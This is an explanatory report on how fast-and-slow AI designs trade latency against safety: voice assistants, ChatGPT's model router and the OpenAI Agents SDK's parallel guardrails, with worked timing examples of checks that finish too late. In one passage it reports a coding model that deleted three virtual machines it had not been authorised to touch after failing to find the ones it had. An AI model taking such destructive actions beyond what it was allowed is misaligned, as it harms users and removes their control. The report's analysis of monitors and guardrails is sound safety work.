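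Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, did measure safety, though in text answers rather than games. Their method lets a single model write its answer while it is still thinking, with no extra training, and pause the writing when its thinking falls behind. On 200 harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers to 12.5% when it finished thinking before writing and to 10% when it did both at once. With an instruction to check each request for safety, the rates fell to 0% and 0.5%, a difference of one answer. Thinking and writing at the same time cut the median wait for the first word from 32 to 22 seconds, which is still far too long for a conversation.

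## Voice assistants that speak while a slower model reasons

People in conversation usually leave a gap of only about 200 ms between one speaker and the next, as Levinson and Torreira (2015) found in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* describes a comparison of answers to yes-or-no questions in ten spoken languages, where the gap averaged 208 ms overall and language averages ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. A newer study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 ms.

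People in conversation usually reply sooner than they could if they started planning only when the other person stopped. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) reports that people need 600 to 800 ms to name a drawing of a common object and often a second or more to prepare a simple sentence. They keep the gaps between turns short by planning an answer while the other person is still talking and predicting when that person will stop. In one quiz experiment, people answered about 300 ms sooner when the decisive clue came early in the question. Meyer adds that an unexpectedly long gap can signal reluctance to agree to a request. A voice assistant therefore has to start speaking well within a second to sound natural, which leaves a reasoning model almost no time.

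### The talker and the reasoner

One solution is to let a fast model talk while a slow one reasons. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes an early design of this kind, Google DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner. The Talker replies to every message. The Reasoner works through problems in several steps, calls tools such as web search, and writes its conclusions into a shared memory as a structured record of beliefs about the user.

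Christakopoulou and colleagues tried the design on a text-based sleep coach. Its record has fields for the user's sleep problem, goals, habits, barriers and bedroom, and for the current coaching phase (understanding, goal-setting or planning). Before each reply, the Talker reads the latest version of the record. If the Reasoner is still working on the last message, that version is out of date, but the Talker also reads the conversation, so its reply usually makes sense. For example, it can ask what keeps the user awake without an updated record. Once the record shows the planning phase, the Talker has to wait for the Reasoner, because a good plan takes several steps and may need a search.

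The Reasoner also writes the phase, so the signal for the Talker to wait can come too late. In the paper's example conversation, the user mentions noise and light in the bedroom and asks for a plan to deal with them. The record still gives the phase as "understanding", so the Talker makes up a plan without the resources a search would have found, and recommends blackout curtains against noise. The phase changes to "planning" only after the user's next message, and the Talker then copies out the Reasoner's plan. This slower plan is not obviously better, because it begins with calming wall colours, which suit the user's new request for a serene atmosphere but do nothing about noise or light.

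Christakopoulou and colleagues call the hasty plan a "snap judgement". They suggest that the Talker should eventually decide whether a request needs the Reasoner, which would make the fast model the router. Their evaluation consists of example conversations, with no scores or response times, and the Talker and the Reasoner both ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how often the Talker answers too soon or how much time the split saves.

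### How developers build it now

In most current versions, the fast model decides when to ask for help. LiveKit, a company that makes software for voice agents, describes pairing a small, fast model with a larger reasoning model in its guide *The talker-reasoner pattern for voice agents*. The two are connected by an asynchronous tool, which acknowledges a request immediately and delivers the result later. If a caller asks how electric vans would change a delivery company's costs over five years, the fast model calls the tool, tells the caller it is looking into the question, and keeps talking. Its instructions forbid it to guess the answer in the meantime.

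OpenAI uses a similar division in GPT-Live, the voice system it introduced in July 2026. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the voice model can listen and speak at the same time, and that audio travels on a separate path from everything else, so a slow tool can delay its own result but can't interrupt the sound. To save time, the system loads the conversation into the background model before the voice model first needs that model's help. ChatGPT used GPT-5.5 as the background model, and developers who build on GPT-Live can now choose GPT-6 Astra or another company's model.

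Developers can send background results straight to the voice model or have their own software review them first. Either way, the voice model paraphrases the result, as OpenAI trained it to do, so a correct result can still change before the caller hears it. Interrupting the voice doesn't stop the background work. A caller who says "stop, don't book that" may silence the assistant while the booking goes through, unless the developer's software cancels it.

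Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* reports how soon each model in the table began to speak in one test and how many spoken reasoning questions it answered correctly in another. The company's voice model alternates between taking in 200 ms of sound and producing 200 ms, and hands harder work to a background model.

| Voice model | Delay before speaking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, alone | 0.40 s | 75.7% |
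| Thinking Machines, with background model | not reported separately | 96.5% |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s | 71.8% |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, more reasoning | 1.63 s | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s | 96.6% |

Reasoning before speaking made the single models more accurate but slower to reply. Using a background model gave similar accuracy, and in principle the caller still hears a first word after 0.40 seconds. But that word may be only a filler such as "hmm", and Thinking Machines does not report how long the caller waits for the actual answer.

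The designs also differ in how much of the conversation the slow model receives. Thinking Machines sends it the whole conversation, while LiveKit sends only a focused question. If a caller mentioned kidney disease three minutes earlier, LiveKit's slow model would receive that information only if the fast model included it in the question.

When the result is ready, the caller may be in the middle of another question. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* gives developers three options: interrupt at once, wait for a pause, or add the result silently to the model's context. Google advises against interrupting except for critical alerts. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can't work this way and pauses until the tool has responded, according to an answer in *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, a thread on LiveKit's forum.

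### Checking speech while the caller listens

Once a caller has heard a bad answer, a voice assistant can only add a correction, whereas a chat program can delete the answer, possibly before the user reads it.

The standard safeguard is to check a transcript of the assistant's speech as the reply is generated. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a toolkit that runs these checks each time the transcript grows by 100 characters and once more when it is complete. If a check finds a violation, it cuts off the reply. OpenAI expects the cutoff to come "often" before the user hears the unsafe part, because a model usually writes faster than it speaks. Developers can also check every 500 characters, or only at the end. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 15 characters a second, 100 characters take nearly seven seconds to say and 500 take 33, so the protection depends heavily on how far the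 transcript runs ahead of the voice.

Checking the caller's words instead doesn't reliably solve this, because the transcript can arrive after the model has started to answer. However, a developer can turn off automatic replies and check the request first.

OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends running checks while the conversation continues. A failed check can block a pending action, such as a payment, and send the voice model an instruction to stop speaking. The system confirms roughly when the instruction has reached the model, but the caller's speaker may still be playing audio, so the developer has to mute playback to be sure it is silent.

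A developer who wants an inline check has to hold back the audio until it passes, which delays every reply. Speech that fails the check also stays in the model's context, so the model may continue as if the caller had heard it. OpenAI tells developers to test for this.

### A wrong dose

Suppose a caller asks how often to take a painkiller whose leaflet allows one tablet every eight hours. Half a second later, the fast model begins: "You can take two tablets every four hours. Take them with food, and drink plenty of water with each dose." The reply has 105 characters and takes seven seconds to say. As it starts speaking, the fast model passes the question to a background model, which needs eight seconds to answer. An output check takes half a second. These times are illustrative.

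When the first check reports, the caller has heard about

$$h = r\left(\frac{N}{g} + c\right)$$

characters, where *r* is the speaking rate, *N* the length of transcript that triggers the check, *g* the rate at which the transcript grows, and *c* the time the check takes. With *r* = 15, *N* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, a transcript that grows at 60 characters a second gives *h* ≈ 33. One that grows only as fast as the voice gives *h* ≈ 108, more than the whole reply.

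| Time after the question | Transcript four times as fast as the voice | Transcript as fast as the voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | reply begins | reply begins |
| 2.7 s | check stops the reply after "You can take two tablets every" | reply continues |
| 3.3 s | silence | caller has heard the complete wrong dose |
| 7.5 s | silence | reply ends |
| 7.7 s | silence | check reports the error |
| 8.5 s | background model returns the right dose | background model returns the right dose |

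Even in the better case, the caller has heard the wrong number of tablets. A model that produces speech 200 ms at a time is presumably closer to the worse case, because it can't generate words far ahead of the audio.

If the caller starts another question when the reply ends and the assistant waits for a pause, the correction comes about a second after the 8.5-second mark, because a typical turn lasts around two seconds. If the caller hangs up first, they never hear it. A wrong dose is a good reason to use Google's option to interrupt.

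The example also assumes, optimistically, that the check can recognise a wrong dose in half a second. A small model without the leaflet would probably miss it. It would be safer to use a cruder rule that bars the assistant from mentioning any dose until the background model has answered. A search for words such as "tablet" and "milligram" could enforce this almost instantly. But at the toolkit's default interval, the search doesn't start until the transcript reaches 100 characters, so the caller would still hear "You can take two tablets". An interval of 25 characters would stop the reply before the number if the transcript runs far enough ahead of the voice. If it only keeps pace, the developer has to hold the audio back.

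It is better for the fast model to say that it is checking the leaflet, then give no answer until the background model has finished. Eight seconds is a long wait on the phone, but a short acknowledgement lets the caller know that the line hasn't dropped. LiveKit goes further and advises against background delegation for prices and medical guidance, where a user will accept a brief pause while the assistant confirms the answer. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes an older design that suits such calls, in which one model turns speech into text, another works out the answer, and a third reads it aloud. A developer can approve the text before the third model reads it.

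### Are spoken answers less safe than written ones?

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the model with the company's previous voice mode, so its safety scores don't show how the split itself affects safety. The card reports large improvements on difficult recordings from real users. On a scale where 1 is best, the score for requests about illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 to 0.97, and the score for self-harm rose from 0.89 to 0.96. Emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI built the test around cases that the old one had handled badly. The scores also rate the model's response as a whole. In use, OpenAI's live checks can interrupt a reply or end the call, but the card doesn't report how many seconds of an unsafe answer a caller hears first.

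Comparisons of model safety with speech and text disagree. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested models on matching spoken and written inputs. The models refused harmful requests about as often in both forms, but they were often worse at protecting secrets such as account numbers when the request was spoken. The failures were much larger when the danger lay in who was speaking or what was happening in the background, which a model has to hear. In many such cases, the models answered as usual. An output check that uses only a transcript would probably miss the same clues.

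*RedVox* (2026), which tested speech models in several languages, found speech the most vulnerable form of input, with 10 to 44% of responses unsafe or controversial. Part of the disagreement may come from its broader measure, which counts controversial answers as well as unsafe ones. Among the open models, spoken requests generally led to less safe answers than written ones. Adding a recording of silence or noise to a written request increased harmful answers, by up to 20% for Voxtral. The words were identical, so receiving any audio at all seems to make these models less safe.

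A spoken reply also has room for less than a written one. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) points out that a written answer to someone in distress can acknowledge their feelings, name the danger, say who is at fault and tell them what to do. A listener can't skim, so a voice assistant may have to leave some of this out. Similarly, a medicine leaflet can list ten warnings under the dose, but few callers would listen to all ten.

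## Chatbot routers that choose between a fast and a reasoning model

In most of the voice systems above, the fast model starts talking and decides when to ask for help. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT instead used a separate router for text conversations. The router read each message and chose between a fast model, later named Instant, and a reasoning model named Thinking, which works through a problem before it answers. A wrong choice can give a person in danger a worse answer.

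### The GPT-5 router

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Like Tri-Spirit's two scores, these criteria don't include the harm a bad answer could do.

OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. These signals are reasonable for a question about tax or chemistry, but less trustworthy when a user is unwell, because someone in a manic episode may well prefer the answer that agrees with them. OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

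Within a week, Fortune (2025) was covering a user backlash against the router, although William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told the magazine that combining models this way dated from around 2018. The Decoder reported that OpenAI responded by letting users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes and bringing back an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected most people to want Auto.

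### Routing by risk

A message such as "I can't do this any more" is short and needs no tools, so a router that looks for complexity would probably send it to the fast model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Routing would then depend on the stakes of a conversation as well as its difficulty.

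The justification was deliberative alignment, a training method from 2024 in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI reported that models trained this way followed the rules more consistently and were harder to persuade to break them.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. He also acknowledged "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o. Routing each message separately gives the router repeated chances to notice a problem, but it can also miss one it caught earlier. If it recognised 80% of distressed messages, and its errors were independent, a person who wrote five of them would get the reasoning model every time in only a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In the rest, the fast model would answer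 at least one message, so the person could be moved back and forth between models during a crisis.

### From a router to a slider

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant for everything. The Decoder noted that the change also ended the distress routing. OpenAI justified it by citing the new fast model's better safety scores.

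Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 it became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a release note reprinted in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from the same year, still described a "single auto-switching system". In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers one model for both quick and slow answers, with a slider for how much it thinks, while free users got a smaller model and a Think button, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had already announced its plan to merge the two models in the GPT-5 card.

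By late 2026, the user makes most of the choices the router used to make.

| Plan | Who decides how long ChatGPT thinks |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | the user, with the Think button |
| Plus and Pro | the user, with the slider |
| Business | the user, but ChatGPT can add reasoning to Instant answers unless this is turned off |
| Enterprise and Edu | the user, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing |

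The last two rows come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

It is less clear whether risk still triggers a switch. In October 2026, OpenAI told Plus and Pro users in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that Instant would not think longer about complex requests, even if asked to, but that ChatGPT could "still switch automatically for safety". Risk would then have been the only reason for an automatic switch to slower handling on those plans. By early December, OpenAI had deleted the passage without replacing it. The Enterprise page mentions safety routing only for older models. OpenAI may have removed the switch, or may have kept it and stopped describing it.

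Usage quotas also still affect which model a person gets. A subscriber who reaches the limit for the thinking mode may continue with another model, regardless of what the conversation is about.

A newer feature splits fast and slow work within a single answer. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and to add findings later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The user may therefore act on the first lines before the model has finished reasoning about the rest.

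### Is the reasoning model safer?

Readers can check the premise behind distress routing directly against OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The main test uses difficult conversations modelled on real ones and measures the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's content rules. The "mental health" category covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and "emotional reliance" covers unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

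| Models compared (fast / reasoning) | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fast model of August 2025 | 0.251 / 0.466 | 0.688 / 0.812 | 0.893 / 0.959 |
| GPT-5, fast model of October 2025 | 0.944 / 0.466 | 0.986 / 0.812 | 0.893 / 0.959 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.883 / 0.684 | 0.945 / 0.785 | 0.909 / 0.958 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.995 / 0.915 | 0.938 / 0.955 | 0.938 / 0.963 |
| GPT-5.5, original fast model | 0.996 / 0.820 | 0.965 / 0.915 | 0.839 / 0.868 |
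| GPT-5.5, fast model of June 2026 | 0.991 / 0.820 | 0.989 / 0.915 | 0.967 / 0.868 |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), and the self-harm score is for users who express intent. The fourth row comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which appears to be the latest card with both variants side by side. The GPT-5.5 rows take the reasoning model's scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the fast model's scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update. These rows use a newer test with simulated users, so they can be compared with each other, with some caution, but not with the rows above.

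When OpenAI announced distress routing, the reasoning model was the better choice in all three categories, though it still failed more than half of the mental health cases. About a month later, OpenAI had retrained the fast model with help from more than 170 mental health experts (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025), and its mental health score had risen from 0.251 to 0.944. After that, a router that sent a user with delusions to GPT-5 Thinking was sending them to the model that did far worse on OpenAI's own test.

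The fast model made this improvement without extra thinking time. The same happened with self-harm in 2026, when an update lifted GPT-5.5 Instant from just below the reasoning model to well above it. Training on a particular kind of conversation seems to matter more here than thinking time.

The premise has more support outside mental health. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.2 Instant in eight of the eleven categories, including requests for illicit help (0.953 against 0.827) and hateful content (0.923 against 0.802). It also resisted attempts to get around its rules more often (0.975 against 0.878), although OpenAI traced some of Instant's failures to grading errors. On HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations, Thinking scored 0.63 and Instant 0.48. Part of that gap may come from answer length, because OpenAI warns in later system cards that the test can reward longer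 answers.

The justification for the December rollback was only partly right. GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat the previous reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, in nine of eleven categories, but it did worse in eight than the reasoning model released the same day. The cards give no margins of error, so small differences in score mean little. The test conversations are also deliberately difficult, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

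### More thinking by the same model

Instant and Thinking differed in their training as well as their speed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of thinking time. The slider would make that effect easy to test, since one model now works at several levels of effort. However, OpenAI runs the safety tests in its August 2026 card only at the lowest setting, because most people use ChatGPT that way. This is a sensible way to measure what most users get, but the results don't show whether a higher setting would make answers safer.

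The experiment by Yakushev and colleagues comes close to the missing test. Their model's answers were no safer when it finished thinking before it started writing, but telling it to check each request for safety removed nearly all the harmful answers. Thinking time therefore helps if the model uses it to check for safety.

For agents, long reasoning may even do damage. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when used for coding inside the company, took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, picked three others without asking, and ran a destructive cleanup that may have erased unsaved work. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts is part of the cause. The published comparison doesn't test this, because it compares two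 models rather than levels of effort.

Long reasoning does have one safety advantage that doesn't depend on the answer, because it gives a second system more to inspect. The same card reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning detect problems much better than those that see only its actions, and that detection generally improves as the reasoning gets longer.

### The cost of a misrouted request

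Suppose a router is meant to send every risky request to the reasoning model. The extra harm from its mistakes, per risky request, is

$$\Delta H = m\,(h_{\text{fast}} - h_{\text{slow}})$$

where *m* is the share of risky requests that go to the fast model, and the two *h* terms are the shares of those requests that each model would answer harmfully. All figures in the next table are hypothetical, with *m* = 20%.

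| Case | *h*<sub>fast</sub> | *h*<sub>slow</sub> | Extra harmful answers per 10,000 risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model safer | 5% | 2% | 60 |
| No difference | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Fast model safer | 1% | 2% | −20 |

In the second case, the router's choice doesn't affect safety. In the third, each routing mistake makes the user slightly safer, so a router that made no mistakes would be the least safe. Improving the router's accuracy for the sake of safety is therefore pointless until somebody has measured how safely both models handle the kind of request in question.

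GPT-5.2's test scores can't be used as real harm rates, but they suggest which model is safer for each kind of request. The reasoning model gave fewer unsafe answers than the fast model on illicit requests (4.7% against 17.3%) and self-harm (3.7% against 6.2%), but more on mental health (8.5% against 0.5%). A single "acute distress" category is therefore too coarse for routing. It could include both a person planning suicide and a person who believes the television is sending them messages. On these figures, the person planning suicide should go to the reasoning model and the other should stay with the fast one.

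The router probably misses the least obvious risky requests, and the fast model may overlook the danger in these too. If so, *h*<sub>fast</sub> is higher for the missed requests than the average over all risky requests, and using averages in the formula understates the damage.

### Judging risk before the first word

A router that runs before the fast model delays every answer, including the great majority that carry no risk. If the first word is due within one second and the fast model needs 600 ms, the router has 400 ms. PHILIA's local model needed slightly more than 400 ms just to decide whether a request concerned a robot.

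The router and the fast model can also start at the same time. The router then adds no delay as long as it finishes before the fast model's first word is ready, and ChatGPT can discard the fast answer if the router picks the reasoning model. If the router is slower, the designer must either delay every answer or let some unsafe ones begin, as with an output check on a voice assistant.

A router can't easily be both fast and accurate, because the danger often lies in the history of a conversation. OpenAI's mental health tests typically use very long conversations for that reason, and a router that reads only the latest message would miss much of what makes them difficult. One remedy is to assess the earlier messages while the user is typing, so that the router only has to judge the new message when it arrives.

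Risky conversations are also rare. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users, or 150 in every 100,000, have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a router recognises 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of other users, which would be good for such a quick judgement. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so roughly seven out of eight flagged users would show no such signs.

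OpenAI does not seem to have published how fast its router is or what share of risky messages it misses. The commercial routers that did no better than random choice in tests by Wang, White and colleagues were judging how difficult requests were. Risk may be easier to spot than difficulty, because it depends more on the subject of a request.

A false alarm does less harm in a chat than on a motorway. The user waits a few seconds longer and, in 2025, the tone also changed abruptly, which may explain some of the anger among GPT-4o users. By using one model for the whole slider, OpenAI wants a slower answer to feel like the same model taking more time. If that works, a designer could escalate on much weaker signs of danger, at least for the kinds of request where more thinking has been shown to help.

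## Safety checks that run alongside the agent

A late safety check lets a few unsafe words through when a chatbot only writes text, but it may let through a payment when an assistant can also use tools. OpenAI's Agents SDK, an open-source toolkit for building agents, carries this risk by default because it starts the agent and its check of the user's request at the same moment.

### How an input check works

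OpenAI calls these checks guardrails. The toolkit's Python documentation, *Guardrails*, describes a check on the user's message in three steps:

1. The check receives the same message as the agent.
2. The developer's own function judges the message, often by calling a small, cheap language model.
3. If the function reports a violation, the SDK raises an error and halts the agent.

Starting the check and the agent together gives the fastest response. But OpenAI warns that if the check fails, the agent may "have already consumed tokens and executed tools before being cancelled". A developer can turn this mode off so that the agent starts only after the message has passed the check. The JavaScript version also runs them together by default, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* page for that version recommends the waiting mode "when you prefer safety and cost over latency".

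### A payment that beats its check

Suppose a message asks a household assistant to send $600 to a fraudster's account. The fraud check takes 800 ms. The agent calls the payment tool after 500 ms, and the money leaves 100 ms later, before the check finishes. The times are illustrative.

| Time | Start together (default) | Check first | Start together, hold the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | check and agent start | check starts | check and agent start |
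| 500 ms | agent calls the payment tool | check still running | software holds the agent's call |
| 600 ms | money leaves | check still running | call still on hold |
| 800 ms | check fails, agent stops | check fails, agent never starts | check fails, software drops the call |
| Time at which a harmless payment goes through | 600 ms | 1,400 ms | 900 ms |

A bypass happens when the first effect comes before the verdict:

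$$t_{\text{call}} + t_{\text{tool}} < t_{\text{check}}$$

The money leaves at 600 ms, before the check finishes at 800 ms. A 550 ms check would finish before the money left, but it might still be too late, because the request would already be on its way to the bank and stopping the agent wouldn't recall it. For a tool on somebody else's server, the check should finish before *t*<sub>call</sub>.

Checking first delays every request by the full 800 ms. Holding only the payment delays it by

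$$\max(0,\; t_{\text{check}} - t_{\text{call}}) = 300 \text{ ms}$$

and doesn't delay requests without a payment at all. The SDK's two modes don't include this arrangement, but a developer could build it by making the payment tool wait for the verdict. If one payment request in 1,000 is fraudulent, checking first costs the 999 honest ones about 13 minutes of waiting in total, and holding the payment costs them 5 minutes. Either seems a fair price for stopping a $600 theft.

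A check that is faster on average can still finish after the agent's first call. Suppose the call comes after an average of 1,000 ms, with a standard deviation of 150 ms, and the check takes an average of 800 ms, with a standard deviation of 100 ms. If both times are independent and normally distributed, the call comes first about 13% of the time. A developer who tries the assistant five times has about an even chance of seeing the check finish first every time.

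### Complaints from developers

In March 2025, less than four weeks after the first version of the SDK, the user rach (2025), in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, proposed a code change that would make the agent wait until the input checks finished. In the example given, an agent with access to files might delete one before the check that forbids deletion finished.

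A maintainer at OpenAI closed the proposal three days later, replying that the behaviour was intended and that developers could run the check themselves before starting the agent. When rach asked why, the answer was that running the two together reduces latency, because the agent has already made progress by the time the check passes.

In *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc later reported a different fault. In version 0.1.0, from June 2025, tools still ran after the check had failed and the SDK had raised its error. A developer might accept the trade-off of starting an agent early, but letting it continue after a failed check has no benefit.

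Later in 2025, OpenAI added the setting that makes the agent wait, but left the parallel mode as the default. OpenAI (2026) fixed a case of the second fault in version 0.14.1, released on 15 April. According to the release notes, reprinted in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, the SDK now stops tools in streamed runs, which deliver their output piece by piece, once it detects that an input check has failed. The fix can't stop the payment in the example, because the check hasn't returned a verdict by 500 ms.

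### Why a lookup can go ahead

If the agent had used those first 500 ms to look up last month's electricity bill, the failed check would have wasted only some tokens. A designer can therefore follow the rule that Wang, Liu and colleagues used in their simulated shop, where lookups ran immediately and changes waited for review.

*SPECMEM* (2026) tested such a rule in a simulation of software that runs guessed tool calls early. Each run had 400 calls, 45% of them irreversible. Running every guess caused 124 wrong irreversible actions. Running only the guesses the model was confident in caused fewer, but still some. A gate that held back every tool with declared side effects caused none, and about 214 safe calls still ran early.

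The gate ran no wrong risky calls early because it is designed never to run a risky call early. The more informative figure is the number of correctly guessed risky calls it delayed, which was about 41. The simulation guessed by repeating the user's last call to the same tool, so about three-quarters of its risky guesses were wrong. If the guesses were more accurate, the gate would delay more correct calls.

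The gate also depends on accurate declarations, and some lookups have effects. A web search sends its query to another company, so it discloses any diagnosis the query contains. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which describes agents that operate apps and websites, adds a special confirmation before irreversible steps such as a click on "Pay now". But it still applies its ordinary check to reversible steps, because there may be no component that could undo a mistake.

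### Agents and tools outside the checks

Larger assistants often pass a task along a chain of agents. A reception agent might read the message and hand it to a billing agent, which makes the payment. The SDK's checks cover different parts of this chain.

| Check | What it examines | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | the user's message | only at the first agent |
| Output check | the final answer | only at the agent that gives it |
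| Tool check | a tool call before it runs, or its result afterwards | at each function tool that has one |

If the developer attaches the fraud check to the billing agent as an input check, it never runs, because input checks run only for the first agent in the chain. If the developer attaches it to the reception agent instead, it runs but covers only the user's message, so it can't detect a false account number in an invoice that the billing agent opens later. An output check runs only after the payment has been made.

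A tool check can examine the payment itself, but only if the payment tool is a function tool, one that the developer has defined through the SDK. Tool checks don't cover the tools that OpenAI hosts, including web search, file search, a code interpreter and connections to other companies' tools. They also don't cover the built-in tools that control a computer, run commands or edit files. Handoffs from one agent to another have no tool check either, and an agent that serves as another agent's tool has no direct option for one. These omissions are serious because a command that deletes a folder can do more damage than most function tools.

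OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* still described the same limits for all three kinds of check in late November 2026. It told developers not to rely on input and output checks alone in such chains and to put validation "next to the tool that creates the side effect".

### A verdict that goes out of date

A check can finish in time and still fail, because conditions may change between the check and the action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, the assistant confirms that an account holds $900 and approves a $60 payment, but another payment reduces the balance to $40 before the $60 leaves the account.

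If such changes occur at random, at an average rate λ, the probability of at least one during a gap of length *g* is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda g}$$

If changes happen once every ten minutes on average, the chance of at least one happening during a three-second gap is 0.5%, compared with 39% for a five-minute gap.

Three seconds is realistic for an agent that operates a desktop computer. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports more than three seconds between the agent's screenshot and its click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a web page can change after the agent has chosen a button, so that the click does something else. This problem is common among ten open-source browser agents, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field.

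The natural remedy is to check the screen again just before acting. In the desktop proposal, the system takes a fresh screenshot and cancels the click if the screen has changed suspiciously, ignoring harmless changes such as a blinking cursor. The check can take up to half a second, which is short compared with the existing delay. It makes the gap between looking and acting much shorter but doesn't eliminate it.

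Results for agents that use software tools are modest so far. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks and combined three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked data has changed, and fusing tools. Together, the defences reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%.

Blocking every action based on out-of-date information would be too strict. If the balance falls from $900 to $850, the $60 payment is still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) therefore counts two kinds of error: unsafe actions that go through and interventions that block safe ones. A guard that reacts to any change in the balance makes the second kind of error, which it could avoid by rechecking whether the account holds at least $60. The paper also tested the model's stated confidence as a gate and found it insufficient, because the model has no information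 about what has changed. Rechecking is harder when the deciding facts are in another company's system, because the two systems then have to coordinate.

### Rules that decide in microseconds

Checks that call a language model are slow, as the maintainer's argument for starting the agent early assumes, but checks that use fixed rules are much faster. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, measured rule-based decisions in single-digit microseconds. Even at nine microseconds each, about 89,000 would fit into the 800 ms of the fraud check. The measurement covers only the core of the rule engine, without a live agent, so collecting the facts for a decision could take far longer than the decision itself.

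*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a time of the same order of magnitude for a second system, which makes decisions in less than a millisecond without a language model. The system denies the action if its engine crashes, runs out of time or finds no matching rule.

Fast checks can also take an agent's earlier actions into account. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a short record of each task, such as the most sensitive data the agent has seen and whether a person has given approval. A rule can then stop an agent that has read a confidential document from writing to outsiders, even though either action alone is allowed. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of rules, but with up to a few hundred rules it takes little time compared with the language model.

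So there is little reason to run a rule check alongside the agent. An inline rule that allows payments only to known accounts would have stopped the $600 payment at 500 ms, while the fraud check was still running.

Rules are much worse at judging what a user meant. Tallam gives the example of an agent asked to "clean up my calendar for next week". It has permission to cancel each meeting, but the resulting schedule may not be what the user wanted. The proposed rule requires confirmation if a plan cancels more than a set number of meetings. This is a crude substitute for understanding the request, since it could interrupt a user who wants ten meetings cancelled before a holiday and still let the agent cancel a job interview.

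Rules also fail when a fact is missing. The system in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tries each action on a copy of its record of the world and tests whether its rules would still hold. It can allow the action, block it, or return "indeterminate" when the record is incomplete. If a plumber sends new bank details, a list of known accounts can show that the account number is new, but not whether it belongs to the plumber.

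### Waiting for a person

In the Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool, then returns the pending call with the saved state of the run. The developer's software asks someone to approve or reject the call, and the same run continues from the saved state, even if the answer comes much later.

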